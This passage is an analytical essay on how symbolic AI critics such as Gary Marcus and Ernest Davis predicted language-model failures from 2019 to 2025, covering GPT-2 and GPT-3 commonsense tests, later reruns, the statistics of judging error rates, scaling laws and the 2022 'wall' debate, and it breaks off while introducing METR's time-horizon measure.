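# Symbolic critics' predictions of language model failure, 2019 to 2025, and how they turned out

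## Who the symbolic critics are and what kinds of claim they made

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. From OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its GPT-5 in 2025, these models wrote fluent prose, answered questions and produced computer code, and their developers improved them largely by making them bigger. The symbolic critics are researchers who argued publicly during those years that greater size alone would not make language models reliable or generally intelligent, because neural networks need explicit symbols, rules or structured models to reason dependably. The best known are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University. The critics' claims ranged from how a particular model would respond to a single sentence to the future of the whole industry.

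### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called parameters. To train a language model, engineers feed it stretches of text and have it assign a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely. The computer repeats this over an enormous body of writing. According to Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. Nobody gave it a grammar or a list of countries, but when Marcus typed a prompt that said the speaker grew up in Athens and broke off after the word "fluent", the model supplied "Greek".

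Later models usually get further training to follow instructions. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, also learn to write out many intermediate steps before answering, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power, and "pure scaling" means doing only that. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. That same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published what they called scaling laws. They found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as its size, data or computing power grows, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. Many people in the industry drew a much larger conclusion, known as the scaling hypothesis, that enough scaling will produce artificial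 general intelligence (AGI). Marcus argued in Fortune (2025) that virtually the whole generative AI industry rested on that assumption.

AGI here means AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Definitions differ, and a prediction about AGI is only as clear as the definition it uses. Marcus often aimed at something more modest, which he called "robust" AI. It need not be superhuman, but it must apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as dependably as an ordinary adult would.

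### The critique

The argument is older than language models. In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied even numbers that were not in the training set but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the unit for the last digit had been trained only on zeros and kept producing them. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus used this result to distinguish interpolation, or filling in between known examples, from extrapolation, or going beyond them. He argued that neural networks are good at the first and poor at the second.

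A one-line computer program has no such trouble with 15 because it uses a variable, which can hold any value, and this is what makes symbols attractive. Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) described symbols as codes that stand for things, and symbol manipulation as operating on those codes by something like algebra. If x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x is 14, and the same procedure works for any y, even one no one has tried before.

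To understand language, a listener has to keep track of the situations a speaker describes. A video game does a simple version of this by recording where each character stands and what it carries, and updating the record after every move. Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that GPT-2 kept no such record. It had learned which words tend to follow which, so it could put a number where a sentence called for one and still get the number wrong. His strongest claim was that AI systems without detailed, structured models of the world, covering objects, people, events and their causes, "will forever resemble GPT-2". He attributed hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent statement that is false or invented, to the same lack. One of his later examples was ChatGPT's explanation that churros make good surgical instruments because of their compact size.

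The 1997 experiment gave a clear result for a very small network, but extending that result to a model with billions of parameters is an inference. The main dispute is whether a large network trained to predict text well enough forms internal models of the world without anyone building them in. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought so, and said that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that prediction is only one component of comprehension, and that people understand plenty of sentences they could never have predicted. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the other standard reply to the critics in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that over seventy years, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Marcus objected that Sutton's evidence came from closed problems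 such as board games and speech recognition, whereas common sense has no fixed rules or boundaries. This objection concedes much of Sutton's case on closed problems, so open-ended tasks are the better test of who was right.

The critics propose neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to symbolic machinery such as a program interpreter, a search procedure or a proof checker. A standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine to prove geometry theorems. Scientific American called the definition of the category blurry. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) counted the use of code interpreters inside language-model products as neurosymbolic, but they left open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. They also called the neurosymbolic approach likely necessary for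 progress but not sufficient, so a disappointing neurosymbolic system would not refute them.

### The critics, and sceptics of other kinds

Marcus studied how children acquire language before he turned to AI. He is a nativist, meaning he believes that minds start with built-in structure, and he saw GPT-2 as a test of the opposite view, that learning from experience is nearly enough. He is a professor emeritus and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired in 2016, and later Robust.AI. Davis has taught at New York University since 1983, and his faculty profile there lists knowledge representation and automated commonsense reasoning as his fields. The two wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) together, and Davis's everyday puzzles, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, shaped how they tested models.

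Others share much of this view. From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues tested language models on planning problems and concluded that the models could not plan reliably without an outside program to check their plans. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that sentences are built from phrases nested inside other phrases, and that people are born with the principles for building this structure. François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network library Keras while at Google, favours program search, in which a system takes a few solved examples of a puzzle, looks for a short program that reproduces all of them, and runs that program on the new case.

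Case and Danger's system, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), uses program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's reasoning test, for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them does not measure what the neural entry added, but the combined result fits the critics' case for hybrids.

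Newspapers often quote Yann LeCun and Emily Bender, two prominent sceptics of language models, alongside the symbolic critics, but neither belongs to the group, so a correct prediction by either does not automatically support the case for symbols. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, called such models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and Marcus repeated the phrase with approval in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023). But LeCun's remedy is a different kind of learning, for instance from video, where a network predicts the next frame. Marcus replied in 2018 that such systems would still lack explicit variables, and his *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) named LeCun among those who had spent a decade disparaging the neurosymbolic approach. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that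 a system exposed only to the form of language has no access to its meaning. She and her co-authors, among them Timnit Gebru, called large language models "stochastic parrots". They also objected to the models' social and environmental harms, and adding a logic engine would not answer these objections.

### Four kinds of claim

Some of the critics' claims are stronger than others, and most disputes over who was right begin when one side judges one kind of claim as if it were another.

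An item claim is a claim that a named model fails a particular prompt or test. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, reported that when GPT-3 was given a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, it continued, "You are now dead." A class claim is a claim that models of this kind will stay unreliable on a whole class of tasks. Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, forecast that the next model's reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would still be unreliable. A limit claim is a claim that a method cannot reach some goal unless something of a different kind is added. Marcus claimed in the same essay that scaling would prove useful "only to a point" and that trustworthy general AI would need explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning. A market claim is a forecast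 about revenue, profit, adoption or share prices. In August 2023 Marcus asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud, and soon afterwards warned of price wars and thin profits.

One sensible answer to the juice story from a later model would refute any prediction that the story would stay beyond language models, though it would still be true that GPT-3 failed it in 2020. Marcus and Davis made a claim that could be refuted in the same way when they described a children's story from a 1972 doctoral thesis as still outside the scope of AI language technology.

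A class claim is about a rate, and one success is very little evidence about a rate. Calling a model unreliable on some type of question means that its error rate on new questions of that type is higher than a user can tolerate. A single right answer shows only that the rate is below 100%. If a model answers n randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred correct answers in a row are therefore compatible with three errors in every hundred, and whether that is tolerable depends on how the model is used. The questions must also be new. Critics publish their examples, and when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, which is called test contamination, the model can answer a hard question from memory.

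Marcus and Davis made a version of this point about their own example. GPT-3 correctly called the juice mixture safe when given a longer prompt that set out the options, but they wrote that a user could not know in advance which wording would work. The same disagreement surfaced in June 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. Both could be right, because later versions could fix most of the listed errors and still make others of the same kind.

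The weakness of this defence is that a critic who never names an acceptable error rate can maintain it indefinitely, even though repeated successes on individual items are evidence about the actual rate. In Marcus's favour, he made the distinction before GPT-4's release, when he predicted that the model would solve many individual items from earlier tests but still stumble in longer, more complex scenarios. A class claim, unlike an item claim, can easily be reused for the next model, and *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* repeats almost the same text with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4", as Marcus openly acknowledged in it.

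Limit claims are even harder to refute. Only a system that reaches the goal without the supposedly missing ingredient can refute one, so success on a narrower task is not enough. Failure so far does not prove the claim, either. Elon Musk projected in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. A miss would count against his date but leave open what scaling might achieve later. People can also disagree about whether a system contains the missing ingredient. Marcus argued in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) that AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If he is right, the strongest current products are not examples of pure scaling, and their successes cannot refute him. Someone who thinks a language model that runs Python is still a language model will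 count the same successes against him.

Claims about the market depend less directly on how well the technology works. Marcus told Hoffmann in the interview *Not on the Best Path* that a company that cannot eliminate hallucinations has limited commercial potential. But an error-prone product can sell very well, and a price war can make even a dependable one lose money. Marcus was still giving the financial warning in November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, arguing that profits remained elusive.

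### Timeline, 2019 to 2025

| Date | Model | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | |
| September 2019 | | Marcus and Davis, *Rebooting AI* |
| November 2019 | | Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence* |
| January 2020 | | Marcus, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* |
| February 2020 | | Marcus, *The Next Decade in AI* |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| August 2020 | | Marcus and Davis, *GPT-3, Bloviator* |
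| March 2022 | | Marcus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (images) | |
| June 2022 | | Kambhampati and colleagues on planning |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | | Marcus's forecasts for GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| August 2023 | | Marcus on generative AI as a possible "dud" |
| February 2024 | Sora (video), first shown | |
| September 2024 | o1 (reasoning model), preview | |
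| October 2024 | | Apple researchers on mathematical reasoning |
| December 2024 | o3 (reasoning model), announced | |
| June 2025 | | Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking* |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (from Musk's company xAI) | Marcus on o3 and Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| September 2025 | | Marcus in The New York Times on rethinking AI |

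## Tests of common sense in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus first tested a large language model, GPT-2, by typing the start of a passage that any adult could finish and reading what the model added. He posted the first examples, which involved small sums, on Twitter in October 2019. In his January 2020 essay in The Gradient, GPT-2 gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each.

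### GPT-2

Yann LeCun dismissed the Twitter examples as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus then tried prompts with no arithmetic, and GPT-2 got those wrong too. Given a prompt in which the speaker left some keys in a pub and went home, it placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". Given one about a broken water bottle, it said six to eight drops of beer were left. From the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it concluded that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise.

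The language prompts were a little subtler. GPT-2 had matched Athens with Greek and Rome with Italian, so Marcus tried five places that probably appear less often in the training text. GPT-2 got only Figueres, in Spain, right. It gave Creole for a speaker from Mykonos, English for one from Hamburg, and Spanish for those from Cleveland and Trenton. It also made mistakes when the prompt supplied facts it might have lacked. Marcus wrote a prompt stating, among other things, that Delphi is a place in Greece, and asked which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks. Three runs produced Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. The model had learned to put the name of a language there, but could not reliably choose the one that followed from the prompt.

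Marcus also reported that the model scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019. He did not give the number of questions or a human score for comparison, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Marcus concluded from these results that the view that learning from experience is nearly enough had so far failed. He applied the same conclusion to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had predicted in 2015 that machines would gain common sense by encoding thoughts as "vectors", or lists of numbers. Marcus wrote that the results were a clear sign that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches".

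The tests support what he said about GPT-2. The advice about investment also assumes that a bigger model of the same kind would not do much better, which tests of a single model cannot show. OpenAI released such a model, GPT-3, four months later.

### GPT-3 and the 157 tests

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, despite repeated requests, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their prompts for them. Their August 2020 article included six of GPT-3's failures. In the one that became most famous, someone died after drinking a mix of cranberry and grape juice. In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw, which is a saw fixed into a workbench. GPT-3 also had a lawyer with stained trousers decide to wear a clean, stylish bathing suit to court, where a bailiff politely showed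 the lawyer in. When someone who had left clothes at the dry cleaner's asked where they were, the model answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

Marcus and Davis concluded that a hundredfold increase in data had helped only a little, and that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2. They attributed the death in the juice story to word association. Phrases about being unable to smell anything, being very thirsty and drinking something often come before a death in stories, so GPT-3 produced one without any check on whether grape juice is safe to drink.

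The complete results are more mixed than the article suggests. Marcus and Davis listed 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* and marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The tests used only about 80 distinct prompts, because Summers-Stay ran most of them at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero the model always picks the word it rates most probable, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks a less probable one.

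GPT-3's result of 71 out of 157 does not measure its common sense in general, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They also first tested the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled sensibly, without recording how many. The remaining prompts were therefore ones that a closely related model had already failed. Marcus and Davis disclosed all this and called the totals "essentially meaningless".

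The list also shows that Marcus and Davis, who linked to it in the article, printed the worse of GPT-3's two answers for both the table story and a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. At the other temperature setting, GPT-3 had sensibly continued the table story by saying that the host would have to take the table apart. It had also given the lemonade story an acceptable ending, while the printed version drifts into the history of a cremation association. The printed answers are fair evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, since it could answer the same question well once and absurdly the next time, but they are poor evidence that it could not give a good answer. The selection also caused trouble for everyone who later retested the printed examples.

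### The reruns

Retesting began almost immediately. In 2020 one user told GPT-3 that it was Stephen Hawking, answering questions clearly and correctly even when they were silly, and then gave it versions of the GPT-2 prompts. GPT-3 correctly answered what an anvil does to a foot and what happens to people who drink hydrochloric acid, and it inferred that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, A is bigger than C. It still answered that three plates with one cookie on each held eight cookies, but it then generated the questioner's next line too, which corrected the answer to three.

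In June 2022 Scott Alexander made a more careful comparison in *My Bet*, a post explaining why he had bet that image generators would soon overcome similar faults. He gave an improved version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly one marks. This is unlikely to be luck. A model with a 20.6% chance of getting each prompt right, which was GPT-2's rate on the pilot benchmark, would get five or more of nine right about one time in fifty. The calculation is rough because the benchmark and the nine prompts were different tests, but GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2 on these prompts, and Marcus agreed that it was.

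It was harder to tell whether GPT-3 itself had improved between 2020 and 2022. Alexander ran the six failures printed in the GPT-3 article and scored the new version at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that he was "tipping the scales", since someone who retests only past failures can find improvement but never decline. If a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, it will get three right on average when retested on six of its past failures, even though it hasn't changed. If each of these six prompts had a 45% chance of success, the rate on the full 2020 list, GPT-3 would get at least four right about a quarter of the time.

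Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set of prompts, with duplicates and typing errors removed. Of the 80 prompts, they marked 40 as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs were on a log if it started with six, two left and three joined, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Another prompt described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. One of the 2020 answers said the child was born in Barcelona, while the 2022 answer said the birth took place in an airplane.

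The success rate thus went from 71/157, or 45%, to 40/80, or 50%, which Davis and Marcus called a slight improvement. The numbers are too small to show even that. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

√(0.452 × 0.548 / 157 + 0.500 × 0.500 / 80) ≈ 0.069.

The 95% confidence interval for the observed gain of 4.8 percentage points runs from about −9 to +18, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. This interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 157 tests as independent when most of them come from prompts that were run twice. If the second runs added no information, the 2020 sample would effectively be about 80 tests, and the interval would run from −11 to +20. Comparing the two years prompt by prompt would have been a more precise test.

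The comparison may overstate the improvement because the screening on AI Dungeon selected prompts on which a version of GPT-3 had just done badly, so some recovery was likely even without a better model. It may also understate the improvement because the marking scheme was strict and ignored how bad an error was. In one 2022 story, a woman adopted a dog whose owners had to give it up because Katie was allergic. The story handled their chance meeting sensibly and at length, but ended with the dog and Katie as best friends ever since. Davis and Marcus marked it as a failure, as they had the answer about the sawn door. They did note that the 2022 model gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler errors, which their totals could not show.

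The results depended a good deal on the marking. Alexander ran the same six prompts as Davis and Marcus, on versions of GPT-3 available within weeks of each other. They marked the answers as follows.

| Prompt | Alexander, in *My Bet* | Davis and Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Right | Flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | Right | Success |
| Lawyer with a clean bathing suit | Half right | Failure |
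| Whether to buy Jack a top | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Right | Success |

The two answers about the bathing suit began with almost the same fifteen words. Davis and Marcus marked theirs as a failure because it went on to suggest that a court might allow the outfit in hot weather.

Alexander had called his post a bet that scaling would fix such errors, but size may not have been what changed. Marcus identified the 2022 version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, so the rerun did not test the effect of size alone. It is not evidence for symbolic methods either, because the further training was also neural-network learning and added no rules or logic engine.

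Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen prompts, asking only for short answers, and it got every one right. They included the story from the 1972 thesis about buying Jack a top, which Marcus and Davis had called out of reach less than three years earlier. The fifteen correct answers are weaker evidence about everyday questions in general, since by the rule of 3/n they are compatible with an error rate of up to about 20%.

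### Wording and memory

Defenders of GPT-3 had two standard replies to a failed prompt, and the critics had one to a successful retest.

Defenders first replied that the prompt was at fault. The blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) argued most starkly that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work, not that the model cannot do the task. Marcus and Davis had anticipated this reply with a longer version of their juice prompt, but it offered only two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 knew grape juice was harmless. Anyone who keeps rewording a question and stops at the first right answer will also overestimate what the model can do.

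Alexander's other reply was better. He argued that some of the "wrong" answers were good predictions of what people write. Hardly anyone from Trenton, New Jersey, tells another American, in English, that they speak fluent English, so a sentence in which one of them claims to speak a language fluently probably does end in "Spanish". When he instead had GPT-3 complete a sentence about the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered "English". The model also failed the prompt about the keys in the pub when it was an unfinished anecdote, but when he asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. Unfinished stories are a flawed test of a text predictor, because the tester wants the logical ending and the model has learned the likely one. But this flaw doesn't explain the wrong answers about the sawn door or the frogs, where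 the likely ending and the logical one are the same.

Prompt wording remained a problem years after GPT-3's release. *Running cognitive evaluations on large language models* (2023), a guide to testing models with methods from psychology, still listed sensitivity to prompts among the questions under debate.

The critics replied that the tests might be contaminated, since Marcus and Davis had published their prompts. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his June 2022 answer to Alexander, Marcus raised the possibility that OpenAI had added specific examples to the training set, and said that outsiders could not check because the company kept the set secret. Alexander had tried to check by pairing each prompt with one that was similar in concept but worded differently, and he found no sign that OpenAI had planted the answers. The user who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the prompts and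 found that the model did just as well.

Both checks were small, especially the second. It is also unclear how much publishing a prompt helps later models answer it. Many web pages that repeat the juice story include the wrong answer, and a model that copied them would also say that the drinker dies. But the original article also explained the errors, noting that one can tip a table on its side or take off its legs. By 2023, a right answer to one of these fifteen prompts was therefore weak evidence about reasoning, however GPT-4 arrived at it. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus complained that nobody could predict which problems it would solve without knowing what was in its training set.

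### Marcus's appeal to classes of task

Marcus replied to Alexander that the real question was whether the general phenomena could be replicated, not how a model handled the exact strings he and Davis had typed, so his answer did not depend on contamination. The 2020 article had sorted its examples under headings such as biological, physical and social reasoning and object tracking, and he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that GPT-3 or its successors had solved any of these. He conceded that some examples had been weak, because a critic with borrowed access and about 150 tries can form only "a pretty good hunch". He still offered Alexander a bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and the model had essentially the same architecture with more data, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

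Researchers had recently found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. Davis added them to a question about when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that one must first bury the cow, that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and that the cow would therefore be alive again in nine months.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the prompts on different grounds. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples…*, he wrote that he saw them as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, not as benchmarks or long-term bets. Failures of common sense counted as evidence against that hypothesis. On this view, a later model's success would matter much less, because a machine can match a human ability by other means, as an airplane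 flies without flapping its wings. This is a reasonable use of the prompts, but it gives up any forecast of what language models will be able to do, and Marcus was making one.

The headings in 2020 already named classes of task, so Marcus did not invent that defence after the retests. But the proposed bet, "Lots of failures within a day", counts failures without counting attempts. A model that goes wrong once in a hundred questions will yield ten failures to anyone who asks it a thousand, so Marcus could have won against a very reliable system. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a page of further trials from 2022, Davis described the results as somewhat cherry-picked for failure and noted that he had left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 had got right. Marcus expected fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" from GPT-4 and thought that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead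 of one. Neither man was recording the number of attempts needed to produce an error, which would show whether a class of task was becoming easier.

### New questions, 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since measured error rates on larger sets of questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading models now come close to human scores on most of the older multiple-choice benchmarks, but some of these benchmarks are defective. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a problem with HellaSwag, a widely used test in which a model picks the most plausible next sentence. Models often choose the same answer even when researchers replace the question with irrelevant text. Davis reviewed 139 common-sense benchmarks in 2024 and found noisy labels and narrow coverage in many. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that Marcus was wrong about the class.

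Altered versions of well-known puzzles are more informative. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, each changed so that the old solution no longer worked. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, mostly because they repeated the solution to the original puzzle. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap. Familiar phrasing had similarly led GPT-3 to write in 2020 that the juice drinker died.

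Tang's questions are more like those of Marcus and Davis. *BrainBench* has 100 of them in 20 categories, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The idea came from a question about a nearby car wash that the company Opper AI had asked 53 models, most of which recommended walking. The best of the eight models Tang tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with extra thinking time, answered correctly 80.3% of the time, but it got only 74% of the questions right on every run. Tang reports ten runs per question but counts 300 responses per model, which implies only three runs. With so few, a model can easily get a question right every time without being reliable on it.

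The set has the same bias as the 2020 prompts, because Tang built the categories from failures that people had already noticed in language models. A 20% error rate on these questions therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on ordinary ones. Tang also had no formal human baseline, so the claim that any adult would find the questions trivial is an assumption. The comparison between models is sounder, since all eight answered the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%, and its GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without extra thinking time. A gain of 31 points on questions chosen to defeat such models is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view in 2022 that only the examples were changing, not the underlying weakness. He was right, though, that the weakness would outlast his examples. The eight models averaged 40% on questions like the one about the rental car, where an object has to make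 the journey too, and none of them ever answered three of the hundred questions correctly. Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

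## The 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus in March 2022, almost two years after GPT-3 and eight months before ChatGPT. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers, as all large language models do. The title became a running joke in the industry. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) recalled LeCun replying that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writing, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Marcus was more guarded in the essay itself than in its title, writing that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits".

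### What Marcus wrote

Marcus opened with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a proponent of deep learning. Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

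Marcus's other warning was about driverless cars. A Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode had recognised neither a person standing in the middle of a road nor the stop sign the person was holding up, so the human driver had to take over. Marcus argued that deep learning suits jobs like tagging photos, where mistakes do little harm, and is dangerous where a single unusual case can kill someone. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars rely on laser sensors and detailed maps prepared in advance as well as neural networks, so their success doesn't show whether scaling alone would have been enough. Marcus gave no date for either warning and qualified the one about radiology with "at least for now", so they work better as reasons to distrust earlier hype than as forecasts.

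Marcus thought the scaling laws relied on a poor measure of comprehension, success at predicting words. He also pointed out that they are only observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. He suspected that scaling was already reaching its limits, citing work from DeepMind and elsewhere in which it started to falter on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He gave the example of Replika, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3 and had alleged that Bill Gates invented COVID-19. Another example was a model OpenAI had built to fix such problems, which described eating a sock as a way to bring the brain out of meditation.

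Marcus's remedy was to combine networks with symbol manipulation, and his best evidence was the 2021 NetHack Challenge. NetHack is a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. Marcus thought this was probably because a player who can't memorise the dungeon has to reason about what is in it. He also argued that networks struggled with arithmetic, that symbols make formal verification easier, and that nobody can see inside a network well enough to correct it. His weakest argument in hindsight was that it is foolhardy to make a network relearn from scratch all the knowledge that people have already written down in symbols. Language models learn recipes, history and technical manuals directly from text, without anyone turning them into rules.

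Marcus never defined the wall. He could have meant that prediction error stops falling as models grow, that useful ability stops growing, or that pure scaling will never produce AGI. These claims need separate evidence, because error can keep falling while users notice no benefit, and ability can grow for reasons other than scale.

### Prediction error

In the power law that Kaplan and his colleagues found, a model's error L falls with computing power C roughly as

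L ∝ C^(−0.05),

as long as the model's size and the amount of data grow to match. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much computing power, or about a million times. Each extra dollar therefore buys less than the last even if the law holds perfectly, so diminishing returns alone are no evidence against it. A wall in this sense would be a point beyond which larger models predict text worse than the curve implies.

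GPT-4 did not hit a wall in the sense of the scaling laws breaking down. OpenAI reported in 2023 that a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. This reading of "wall" is therefore the least favourable to Marcus, but he had not committed himself to it. He had written only that the laws might not hold forever, and he thought they measured the wrong thing.

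### The slowdown of 2024

GPT-4 also shows that useful ability had not stopped growing by March 2022. OpenAI demonstrated the model to Bill Gates that August, and Marcus called it a "huge advance" in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, his early 2025 review of his own essay.

Marcus got better evidence in November 2024, when several news organisations reported that OpenAI and its competitors were gaining less than they had hoped from larger runs of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Altman replied to the reports that "there is no wall". In December, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because computing power was growing and the supply of text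 on the internet was not.

Marcus also counted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as a convert, because Nadella had said that scaling laws were empirical observations, not laws of physics. But Nadella added that Moore's law had held for a long time. He recommended scepticism and debate, and did not say that the industry had hit a wall.

The models that followed were mostly consistent with the reports. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI reported that it solved 36.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Size still seems to have helped, but training a smaller model to reason helped far more. Musk's company trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, and Marcus found that it confidently described an earthquake in Montana that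 had never happened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps.

Pre-training thus delivered less than its backers expected, as Marcus had warned it might. But his timing was poor. In 2022 he wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and the model that made the largest single jump of the period was released a year later.

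### How long a task a model can finish

The companies responded by spending computing power on reinforcement learning and on longer working before each answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured what this did to useful ability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Then it fits a curve to each model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

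P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β).

H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer.

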